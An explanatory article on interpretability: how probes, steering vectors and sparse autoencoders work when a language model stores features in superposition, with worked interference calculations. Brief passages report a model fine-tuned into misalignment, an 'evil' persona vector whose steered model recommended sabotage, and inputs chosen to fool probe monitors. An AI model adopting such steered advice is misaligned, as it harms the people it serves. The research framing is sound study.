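# Whether probing and steering language models can ignore superposition

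## What does it mean to ignore superposition?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. At each layer of the network, the model holds a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token in the text. Each list usually has several thousand numbers, and the next layer computes new lists from these. Anyone who has the model's weights can record its activations or alter them while the model runs, but the numbers are unlabeled. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information the numbers contain, for instance that a text is in French or that the model's next statement is false.

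*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two approaches to interpreting neural networks. Reverse engineering takes the network apart and then tries to establish what each part does. Concept-based work starts from a chosen concept and looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it. Superposition, the storing of more features than an activation has dimensions, is a serious obstacle to reverse engineering because it leaves the parts mixed together. Researchers doing concept-based work often ignore this mixing. They pick one concept and find one direction for it, without separating out the other features.

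### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents. "Is in French" and "mentions a dog" are plausible examples. The term is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, shaped how superposition is now studied. In it, Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions. They leaned towards defining a feature as whatever a large enough network would represent with a dedicated neuron, but warned against settling on any definition too early.

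What makes features tractable is the assumption that each has its own direction in the space of activations. On this picture an activation is a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token, which is zero if the feature is absent. For a token in a French sentence about a dog, h would contain some amount of the French direction, some amount of the dog direction, and contributions from any other features present. The features may depend on the text in very complicated ways. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the last step, from the feature values to the activation, has to be linear.

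In the additive picture, we can also read a feature's value from h by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If w₁ has length one and is at right angles to every other feature direction, the dot product is exactly f₁, because the other features contribute nothing.

The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak form (some concepts have directions) from a strong form (all of them do). They regard the strong form as refuted for some models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a case that fits the strong form badly. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, although the interpretation of that circle is still contested. Detecting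 or steering a single concept requires only the weak form, and only for that concept.

### More features than dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If a model with two-dimensional activations stores three features, at least two of their directions can't be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues work through the most even arrangement, a triangle with 120 degrees between any two directions. The dot product of any two directions is then −½, so a readout along one direction also includes −½ times the other features' contributions. This unwanted part of the readout is called *interference*.

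If each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), the readouts along the three directions are as follows. The last column shows the result of applying a ReLU, a standard neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Features present | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
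| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is perfect. With two, both appear at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no method could tell from the activation whether all three features were present or none.

Whether this is a good way to store three features therefore depends on how often they occur together. If each is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, then about 99 percent of the tokens with any feature present have exactly one, and the model reads those without error. If each is present half the time, the scheme works poorly. Features that are rarely present are called *sparse*, and many features of language seem to be very sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about several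 of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. Real activations also have far more than two dimensions. The number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model that tolerates a little interference can in principle store many more features than it has dimensions. This does not establish how large the interference becomes when thousands of features share a layer, which has to be calculated separately.

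In their 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work by Arora and co-authors, who suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings might be a sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and to Goh, who extended this to other kinds of vector. They added a demonstration in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial data in which they knew every feature, and trained networks to compress the feature values into fewer numbers and then restore them, for example twenty features through five dimensions. A purely linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were frequently present. As the team made the features sparser, that network began to represent additional ones, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions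 and later in other arrangements, including triangles and pentagons.

The explanation is a trade-off. Representing an additional feature lowers the network's error on inputs where that feature matters, but raises it on other inputs through interference. In a linear network, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit once there are no spare dimensions. With a ReLU and sparse features, the benefit can outweigh the harm. These results led to the paper's *superposition hypothesis*, that real networks behave like noisy simulations of much larger networks in which each feature has its own neuron. The paper acknowledged that it was unclear how much would carry over from toy networks to real ones, and researchers still disagree about how much superposition language models contain.

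### Polysemantic neurons

The hypothesis was appealing partly because it explained why researchers kept finding that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. A neuron here is one coordinate of an activation. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. For example, two features in a plane could have directions at right angles, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes one neuron's value to (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the other's to (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each neuron now responds to both features and is polysemantic. Yet there are still only two features in two dimensions, their directions do not overlap, and rotating them back recovers both features' values exactly.

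For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions, not neurons. They take two conditions from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The rotated pair fails the first condition.

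A direction can point anywhere in the space, along a neuron or between neurons. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't by themselves make a direction hard to find, but overlap between the features could.

### How researchers make probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. To build one for French, a researcher collects texts, labels each as French or not, runs them through the model and records the activations h at one layer. A standard method such as logistic regression then finds a direction v and an offset b for which v·h + b tends to be positive on the French texts and negative on the others. Applying the probe to a new activation takes one dot product and one addition. Labelling is most of the work, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a researcher must first define the concept precisely enough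 to assign the labels.

A *mean-difference direction* is even simpler. The researcher averages the activations on examples that have the concept, averages those on examples that lack it, and subtracts the second average from the first. In the additive model, this cancels every feature that is equally strong, on average, in the two groups. It leaves the concept's direction plus the directions of any other features whose average strength differs between the groups. If the French examples are all recipes and the English ones are all news reports, the result is partly a recipe direction.

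A *steering vector* is a vector v that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. While the model runs, they add a multiple of v to the activation h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv, and the later layers compute from the altered activation. The vector is often a mean-difference direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It averages the activations over prompts for which a chosen target answer is correct, subtracts the average over the other prompts, adds the difference to the activations on those other prompts, and measures how much more probable the target answer becomes. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies the same procedure to models that take in images as well as text. It subtracts the average activation for one class of image from the average for another, adds the difference to the activations at the positions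 of an image, and tests whether the model's caption shifts to the other class.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) come from the other tradition, reverse engineering, and need no labels. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations. Its first half computes a strength for each of many units, called *latents*. Its second half multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training reduces the reconstruction error, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most latents at zero on any given token. There are many more latents than dimensions, so each latent could in principle correspond to one feature even where the features overlap. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were in use. Researchers choose the total number of latents, so it doesn't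 measure how many features the model has, and a latent is at best a candidate for a feature. Researchers look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to name it only after training.

### The shortcut, in a modest and a strong version

To *resolve* superposition is to recover the separate features that a model stores in overlapping directions. SAEs are the best-known attempt. The *shortcut* is to choose and label a concept before looking inside the model, then find and use a direction for it without resolving superposition.

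*Steering large language models* (Wendler, 2024), a short research note, gives an example of ignoring superposition in the additive model. It writes a multilingual model's activation as a sum of three parts: one for the concept under discussion, one for the output language, and one labeled "rest". Making the model answer in another language requires only the difference between two language parts, so nobody has to list the features in "rest", even if there are a million of them and they overlap.

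People who defend this way of working may be making either of two claims. The modest claim is that the task does not require the full set of features. A probe that reliably sorts French texts from English ones on the texts that matter is good enough, whatever else is mixed into its direction. The strong claim is that the direction found is one of the model's own units, a wᵢ in the sum. If the French probe has in fact found a blend of a French feature, an accented-letters feature and a faint trace of "text about Europe", the strong claim is false, but the modest claim is unaffected. A good score is direct evidence only for the modest claim, though researchers may read it as support for both because they have already named the direction.

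How much the difference matters depends on the use. *Detecting* a concept requires reading its presence from the activations accurately enough. *Controlling* behaviour requires that a change along the direction alters what the model does in the intended way, without too many *off-target effects* (changes that the steering was not meant to cause). *Understanding* what the model represents requires more than either, since a claim about the model's own features can be wrong even when the direction works well in practice. Shi and colleagues draw similar distinctions in a scale of six kinds of claim about a feature. The lower claims are that some decoder can recover the feature's value. Higher claims are to have identified the direction itself, or to have changed behaviour through the supposed pathway. The highest level requires an account that correctly predicts the results of experiments it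 was not fitted to.

Success at one use does not guarantee success at the others. *Line of Sight* turned to steering because probes can find directions that play no part in producing the output. According to *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), a vector that reads a concept correctly may still disturb other concepts when added to the activation. The triangle of three features shows how this could happen, since adding the first feature's direction to any activation lowers the readouts of the other two by 0.5 each.

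The case for ignoring superposition is that it makes the work simpler. A monitor for French text has to produce one number per text, and an inventory of everything else the model represents would not obviously improve that number. A probe is trained on labels for the concept of interest, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations and may not devote a latent to that concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that methods trained on labels also avoid the choice of a dictionary size or a sparsity penalty, and recommends them where the concept is crisp and known in advance. If features are sparse, most of the overlapping ones are absent at any moment, and the little interference that remains may be harmless. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become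 a convert to probes, which he called a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

One objection to ignoring superposition is that a user who never separates the features has no list of them to check a direction against. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may be contaminated by other factors that occur alongside the concept. The contamination may do no damage until the inputs change and those factors no longer occur with the concept. A deeper objection is that a search for named concepts can find only what somebody thought to name. Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of all the features because they hoped to make claims about what a model will *never* do, for instance that no feature connected with deception takes part in a certain computation. A collection of probes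 cannot establish such a claim, however accurate each probe is, because the claim covers every feature, including those nobody has thought of.

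## Why can a probe read one concept while the other features stay mixed?

A probe for French produces one number per token. Interference from other features matters to the probe only if it pushes that number to the wrong side of the threshold, and the additive picture of activations lets us estimate how often this happens. Let feature 1 be the named concept, and let every direction have length one. Taking the dot product of w₁ with h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … gives

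w₁·h = f₁ + f₂(w₂·w₁) + f₃(w₃·w₁) + …

The first term is the concept's strength. Each remaining term is interference from another feature, equal to that feature's strength times the overlap between its direction and w₁. Absent features add nothing, so although a model might store millions of features, only those present can interfere with the probe's reading.

### How large the interference is

To estimate the interference, we usually make the simplifying assumption that the directions are independent and that each is equally likely to point anywhere in the m-dimensional space. The overlap between w₁ and another direction wᵢ is then equally likely to be positive or negative, and averages zero. To find its typical size, we can choose coordinates so that w₁ lies along the first axis, which makes the overlap equal to the first coordinate of wᵢ. The squares of the m coordinates of wᵢ add up to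 one, so by symmetry each square averages 1/m. The overlap therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√m, or about 0.016 when m is 4,096.

Now suppose that k features are present, each at strength 1, and that the concept is one of them. The interference is a sum of k − 1 independent overlaps. Their variances add, which gives a standard deviation of

√((k − 1)/m).

If the concept is absent, all k features interfere, and the standard deviation of the interference is √(k/m). When k is large, this is almost the same as when the concept is present. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives both variances and approximates the interference by a normal distribution.

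Suppose k = 100 and a probe reports the concept whenever the readout exceeds 0.5. At a width of 4,096, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.155. The probe misses the concept only when the interference falls below −0.5, which is more than three standard deviations from zero and happens about 0.07 percent of the time. False alarms on texts without the concept are about equally rare. At a width of 512, the standard deviation is about 0.44, so 0.5 is just over one standard deviation from zero, and the probe makes each kind of error about 13 percent of the time.

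The error in this calculation does not depend on the total number of features. With 100 features present per token, the error is the same whether the model can represent ten thousand features or ten million. This is the main reason a probe can work without anyone having separated the features.

Vompa tested the normal approximation in simulations with random directions, using 2 to 24 features present at once, widths from 64 to 512, and 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation came closer to the observed failure rates as failures became rarer. These simulations check the arithmetic, but the directions in a language model aren't random, and Vompa calls the link to language models speculative. We also don't know k for a real model, since counting the features present on a token would require separating them.

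The assumption that all features have equal strength also matters. Without it, the variance is the sum of the squared strengths divided by m, so one feature at strength 10 contributes as much as a hundred features at strength 1. Vompa fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and found that the strengths were very uneven, with a few extreme values.

### Rare concepts

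Whether an error rate of 0.07 percent is negligible depends on how common the concept is. If the concept occurs in one input out of 10,000, then 100 of every million inputs contain it. The wider probe detects nearly all of these, but it also raises a false alarm on about 0.07 percent of the other 999,900, or roughly 690 inputs, so only about 13 percent of its alarms are correct. At a width of 512, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

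Part of this problem comes from the choice of threshold. In the same idealised model, raising the wider probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts false alarms to about four per million inputs, and the probe still catches about 97 of the 100 real cases. The false-alarm estimate relies on the normal approximation far out in its tail, where a few unusually strong features or large overlaps would make it inaccurate. Vompa's simulations can't test this estimate because they could measure failure rates only down to 0.25 percent, or 2,500 per million.

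Raising the threshold doesn't work for the narrower probe. The threshold would have to be about 1.64 to cut false alarms to one in 10,000, but the concept adds only 1 to the readout, so the probe would catch about 7 percent of real cases.

### Why a trained probe can beat the feature's own direction

So far we have used w₁ itself as the readout and treated the interference as noise. In a real model, much of the interference is predictable because the same overlapping features recur in the training texts. A probe fitted to labelled examples can learn to cancel it.

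Suppose, in two dimensions, that the French direction is (1, 0) and the dog direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. If f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the French and dog features, the readout along the French direction is f₁ + 0.6f₂. An English text about a dog, with f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, scores 0.6, which is a false positive at a threshold of 0.5. The probe v = (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the French direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the dog direction. It therefore reads f₁ exactly, even though it points about 37 degrees away from the French direction.

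*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the features "cat" and "happy" to argue that each feature has two vectors that people tend to confuse. The representation vector is the direction the feature contributes to the activation, and the probe vector is used to read the feature's value back. For an accurate reading, a probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, but those representation vectors may overlap heavily with each other.

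A probe in m dimensions can exactly cancel at most m − 1 independent directions while still responding to its own concept, and in superposition there are more features than that. Cancellation also makes the probe longer. The probe v has length 1.25, so interference from features in random directions is 25 percent larger than it would be if the probe were w₁. Training has to balance cancelling some interference against amplifying the rest, based on the mix of features in the training texts. If dogs never appear in those texts, nothing in the data would lead the probe to cancel the dog direction.

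A trained probe detects a concept better than the concept's own direction does only when the interference is uneven, because some features overlap with the concept more than others or tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues analyse an idealised case without this unevenness, in which n features are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions and all vary independently and by the same amount. The best linear readouts there reduce the total squared error by a factor of n/m compared with using the features' own directions. However, working through their formula shows that each of these readouts is the feature's own direction scaled down by m/n. Scaling changes the estimated strength of a feature, but if we scale the threshold by the same factor, exactly the same texts pass.

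Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each feature's probe vector is almost perpendicular to its representation vector, yet every readout is accurate. They start from a set of nearly perpendicular directions, then add one long shared vector to all the representation vectors and a different long shared vector to all the probe vectors. The representation vectors end up nearly parallel to one another, and so do the probe vectors. The readouts stay accurate provided the width grows by a constant factor. The construction needs long vectors, because they also prove that if all the vectors have length close to one and the readouts are accurate, a feature's probe vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector.

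So an accurate probe's weights may differ substantially from w₁, whether or not the model uses what the probe reads. This counts against the strong claim for the shortcut, that the direction found is one of the model's own units. A mean-difference direction does not cancel interference from the other features. Even with perfectly matched groups of examples, it points along w₁, which may be a poor direction for reading the concept.

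### When a linear readout is not enough

In some arrangements, no linear readout can accurately recover a feature's strength. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest such arrangement, which stores two features in one dimension with opposite signs: h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). R² is the share of a feature's variance that a readout explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Because the two features contribute equally to the variance of h, the best linear readout of either one has an R² of exactly ½, no matter how rare the features are.

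A decoder with a ReLU does much better. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), and makes errors only when both features are present and cancel. If each feature is present with probability p, the decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when p is one percent. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe does not show that the feature is missing from the activation.

The limit of ½ in this example applies to estimating a feature's strength, but detecting whether the feature is present can be much easier. A probe that detects a concept also applies a threshold, which is not a linear operation. If the probe reports feature 1 whenever h exceeds 0.5, it raises no false alarms and misses the feature only when feature 2 is also present, which happens in one percent of cases when p is 0.01.

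Elhage and colleagues give another reason to expect many useful concepts to be linearly readable. A typical layer of a neural network begins with a linear map, so a later neuron can respond to a feature in a single step only if a linear readout can pick the feature out. This argument is weaker for a network with many layers. As Vompa points out, researchers have proved that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can decode non-linearly, step by step. A model could therefore store some features too densely for any linear probe to read and still recover them over several layers. How much language models do this is unknown.

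### Reading one feature and reading all of them

The theory of superposition mostly deals with a harder problem than detecting French, namely how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover *every* feature's value. Suppose there are n features, at most k of them present on any input, with strengths between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues require one fixed linear map to recover all n values to within a set error on every such input. They prove that a width proportional to k² log n is enough, and that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) when k is small enough relative to n. The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with the number of features present but only logarithmically with the total number, so for a fixed k, the number of linearly readable features a layer can hold is exponential in its width.

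The k² arises because the map must work on every input, including those where all the overlaps have the same sign. A typical overlap has size 1/√m. When k overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel and their sum is about √(k/m), which is small if m is large compared with k. When all k have the same sign, their sum is k/√m, which is small only if m is large compared with k². With k = 100 and m = 4,096, the sum is about 0.16 for random signs and 1.6 for matching signs.

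Garg and colleagues prove that no design avoids the problem, using a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank cannot exceed the layer's width. An earlier theorem by Alon implies that a low-rank table of this kind must have some off-diagonal entries that are not small. So in a narrow layer, any sufficiently large group of features includes a pair that interferes noticeably. A result from graph theory then shows that at least one probe responds noticeably to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and an input containing exactly k features with same-sign responses pushes the readout past the permitted error. The same bound holds if each probe only has to give a correct yes or no on every input, and adding an offset and an activation function such as a ReLU does not remove it. Those additions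 helped in the one-dimensional example because the inputs that caused errors were rare, but a guarantee for every input has to cover the rare ones too.

A decoder that does more computation needs less width. Compressed sensing is the study of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. One of its standard methods, basis pursuit, picks the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the sets that would produce the observed activation. With suitable feature directions, it recovers all the values exactly at a width of order k log(n/k), which is close to linear in k. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) shows that every method needs at least this order of width for a standard version of the recovery problem.

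But basis pursuit has to be given the feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes that this is unrealistic for a trained network, where researchers must estimate the directions from the activations. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this, but Vompa points out that the standard kind computes its latents with one linear map followed by a simple non-linear function, so it has the same near-quadratic limit. He also tried encoders that refine their estimates over several steps. He replaced one layer's activations in Qwen3-4B with the reconstructions and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss. Better decoding can make this increase smaller, but extra steps alone don't guarantee it. A one-step autoencoder raised the loss by 0.100. An encoder that picked out features one at a time over 32 steps raised it by only 0.041, but another multi-step design raised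 it by 0.132 after 16 steps.

None of these widths is required to read one named concept on typical inputs. The table uses formulas from the proofs by Vompa and by Garg and colleagues to compare widths that guarantee success with a probability of at least 99 percent. The comparison is for a model that has 10 million features with random directions, 100 of them present at once, and a readout that may be off by at most 0.5. Smaller widths may often be enough.

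| Features to read | Inputs on which the reading must work | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| one named feature | one given set of 100 features | about 4,200 |
| all 10 million | one given set of 100 features | about 17,000 |
| all 10 million | every possible set of 100 features | about 2.9 million |

Reading all 10 million features instead of one multiplies the required layer width by about four. Requiring the readout to work on every possible input multiplies it by another 170 or so, which brings the number of dimensions to almost a third of the number of features. A user who wants to detect French doesn't need to read every feature or have the detector work on every possible input. The near-quadratic bound doesn't rule out a perfect readout of one particular concept on every input, since a model could reserve a dimension for that concept and represent all the others in the remaining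 dimensions. In some toy models, training gives the most important features their own dimensions.

### When the interference is not random

Real features often occur together, and their overlaps then stop behaving like random noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* examines this using a collection of Wikipedia text. It takes the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and treats the presence of each word in a passage as a feature. It then trains toy networks like the earlier ones on these features, which have the correlations of ordinary language.

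Some of the interference was helpful. The directions for "Christmas" and "December" overlapped, so when both words appeared in a passage, "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions almost cancelled. The benefit was especially clear for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. When one of these words was the only feature present, the network barely restored it, with an R² near zero. In real passages the R² was above 0.5, because related words supplied much of the evidence. The surrounding words improved the result for 81 percent of the held-out passages containing "Beatles".

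This arrangement was more common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, a standard practice called weight decay. To keep features apart and filter out the interference, the network must use a direction of about length one for every feature. If it exploits correlations instead, the directions can be shorter, which makes the penalty smaller.

Helpful interference makes a concept easier for a probe to detect in ordinary text, but the readout then partly measures the concept's usual context. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where that context is missing. In a passage about December that never mentions Christmas, the context raises the readout even though the concept is absent. In the toy networks, a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed such false alarms. A probe's threshold can do the same, but only if the training texts include enough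 passages with the context but not the concept.

The same experiment suggests that rarer concepts are harder to read linearly. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached an R² of at least 0.5 on the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder to reach that level. As in the one-dimensional example, a threshold may still detect a concept even when R² is low.

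Features that almost never occur together can also interfere with a probe. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model might reuse the same dimensions for "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", since hardly any text is about both. If the two directions overlap positively, a readout for marine biology will also respond to algebra texts. A trained probe can learn to cancel the overlap if its negative examples include some algebra texts, but a researcher who doesn't know about the overlap has no particular reason to include any.

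The argument also weakens as more features become active at once. With 1,000 active features instead of 100, the standard deviation of the interference at a width of 4,096 rises to about 0.49, and the error rate on each side rises from 0.07 percent to about 16 percent, slightly worse than that of the 512-dimensional probe above. The average error rate is also a poor guide when someone can choose inputs to fool the probe, because they can look for texts whose features all interfere in the same direction.

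## What does a steering vector change when features overlap?

A probe only reads an activation, so the worst that interference can do is give its user a wrong answer. With a steering vector, the overlap between features can change what the model does. Let v be a steering vector of length one, added at strength α. The readout along the direction of any feature j then goes from wⱼ·h to

wⱼ·(h + αv) = wⱼ·h + α(v·wⱼ).

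Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, shifts the readout of each feature j by α(v·wⱼ), where wⱼ is the feature's readout direction. This happens whether or not the text contains the feature. The shift is zero only when wⱼ is at right angles to v.

If m = 4,096, α = 8 and v is exactly the concept's direction w₁, the concept's readout rises by 8. An unrelated feature with a random direction typically overlaps with v by 1/√4,096 = 1/64, so its readout moves up or down by about 0.125. A feature whose cosine with v is 0.4 rises by 3.2 (for vectors of length one, the cosine is the dot product). If a feature normally has strength 1 when present, the shift of 0.125 is minor, but the shift of 3.2 makes the overlapping feature look more than three times as strong as it would in a text that contained it.

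The small shifts are usually tolerable because the later layers must already handle errors of that size from ordinary interference. With 100 features present, this interference gives every readout a standard deviation of about 0.156. Across unrelated features, the steering shifts have a variance of α²/m, the same as the interference from α² extra features at strength 1. Steering at α = 8 is therefore about as disruptive as adding 64 features, and doubling α quadruples that number. The table continues this idealised calculation, which assumes random directions and 100 features present.

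| Strength α | Shift in the concept | Typical shift in an unrelated feature | Shift in a feature with cosine 0.4 | Absent, unrelated features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.125 | 3.2 | 0.6% |
| 16 | 16 | 0.25 | 6.4 | 4.5% |
| 32 | 32 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 17% |

The total number of features matters for steering, though it didn't for probing, because the model uses all of its readouts while a probe's user looks at only one. In a model with ten million features, 0.6 percent means about 62,000 absent features that look present. (The same calculation gives about 7,000 without steering, so a real network presumably filters interference more strictly than a threshold of 0.5 does.) The steering shifts also stay the same from token to token, whereas ordinary interference changes with the text. If v happens to push a feature up, it does so throughout the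 reply.

Large overlaps are most likely between related concepts, a pattern Ivanov and colleagues call structural interference. In their example, the features for a hand game overlap with one another, and so do the features for coins, but the two groups are orthogonal. They connect such overlaps with reports that steering one concept often shifts others. How much harm a shift does also depends on which features normally occur together. For example, raising "December" along with "Christmas" may do no damage. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore measures interference from both the features' directions and the statistics of their strengths.

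Some evidence that overlap affects behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Shi and colleagues describe work by Minegishi and co-authors (2026), who argue that training which amplifies one feature also amplifies the features that overlap with it. They fine-tuned the model Gemma 2 2B on a dataset that made it misaligned, then tested the effect of removing the half of the examples whose features were closest to toxic ones. This reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, a larger drop than removing the same number of examples at random. Using a language model to choose which examples to remove worked about as well, so the remedy did not require measuring how close the features were.

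### A good direction for reading can be a poor one for steering

The formula α(v·wⱼ) is only an estimate of the side effect on feature j, because the true size depends on how later layers read that feature. The formula assumes they read it along wⱼ, but they may instead use a vector that cancels some of the interference, as a trained probe does. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the French direction was (1, 0) and the dog direction was (0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of French raises the readout along the dog direction by 0.6. But a later layer that reads "dog" with the vector (0, 1.25) gets the same value as before, because that vector is at right angles to the French direction.

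Suppose someone steers with the French probe from that example, (1, −0.75). This vector is about 1.56 times the French direction minus 0.94 times the dog direction, so adding it makes the activation more French and less about dogs. The negative dog component made the probe accurate, but it becomes a side effect in steering. A mean-difference direction from well-matched examples has no such component, so adding it avoids this side effect even where it detects French less accurately.

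### Contamination from the contrast data

It is hard to find positive and negative prompts that differ only in the target concept. Suppose a researcher is studying a concept other than formal tone, but 70 percent of the positive prompts and 20 percent of the negative ones are formal. If tone has strength 1 when present, the mean difference contains 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 units of the tone direction alongside one unit of the concept direction. If the two directions are at right angles, this vector has length √1.25, or about 1.12. Scaled to length one and added at α = 8, it raises the concept by about 7.2 and formal tone by about 3.6.

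That side effect is larger than the 3.2 from a cosine of 0.4, and it would occur even if all the model's features were orthogonal. So if a steered model becomes oddly formal, that alone doesn't show whether superposition is the cause.

Better contrast data can remove the contamination but not the overlap. The tone terms cancel if formal tone is equally common in both groups, or if every positive prompt is paired with a negative one that differs only in the concept. With perfectly balanced prompts, v = w₁, but adding it at α = 8 still shifts a feature whose direction has cosine 0.4 with w₁ by 3.2. To prevent that, the researcher would have to subtract the part of v that lies along the other feature's direction. This reduces the effect on the concept by about 8 percent at the same strength, and it requires knowing that the other feature exists.

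Even balanced data leaves chance differences between the groups. Suppose each prompt contains 100 independent background features at strength 1, with nearly perpendicular directions, and each group has n prompts. The chance differences then add up to a vector whose squared length is about 200/n. With 100 prompts per group, the vector's length is about 1.4, longer than the concept's contribution. With 1,000 per group, its length falls to about 0.45. Paired prompts greatly reduce this noise because the two prompts in a pair share most of their background features.

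### Building a persona vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) used the published code to make vectors for an "evil" trait in three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

The method starts with a contrast set, in which one group of examples shows the trait and the other does not. A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores how strongly the model's responses express the trait, and the code uses these scores when it extracts the vector. The vector is the mean difference between the two groups. Anything else the scores track, such as rudeness, can enter the vector, as formal tone did above.

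The next choice is which layer to steer. The code had no recommended layer for persona vectors, so Mishra and colleagues followed the original work and used the middle layer of each model. A more careful method is to try every layer on held-out examples and keep the one where steering works best.

They used the recommended strength of 2 on the Qwen model. On the other two models, a strength of 2 produced garbage, so they settled on 1 after reading the outputs. The strengths are not comparable with α = 8 for a vector of length one, because they multiply the raw mean difference, whose length varies between models and traits.

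Finally, someone has to check whether the trait appeared. When asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, the unsteered Llama model recommended setting clear goals, building strong skills and networking. The steered model advised against wasting time on mediocre people and recommended sabotage where necessary.

Steering can have side effects subtler than garbled text, and these need to be measured separately. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Wu and co-authors (2025) that scores replies for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the user's instructions, over a range of steering strengths. With every method tested, the models followed instructions less well as the strength increased. At later layers the concept became steadily more evident with strength, while at earlier layers it increased and then declined. Testing a vector at only one strength can therefore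 be misleading. The benchmark also does not explicitly test whether *other* concepts changed, so a vector that also made every reply more formal might lose no points. To detect such changes, evaluators would need a list of behaviours that should stay the same.

### How much the effect varies between inputs

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at effects on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both now several generations old, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personas and other behavioural traits.

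Each question has one answer that expresses the trait and one that doesn't. The team built a mean-difference vector from the activations at the answer token, then added it at multiples from −1.5 to 1.5. At each multiple, they recorded the model's logit (raw score) for the trait answer minus that for the other answer. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the *steerability*. A positive slope means more steering produces more of the trait.

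Steerability varied widely across inputs in every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope, so the vector pushed the model towards the opposite answer on those inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

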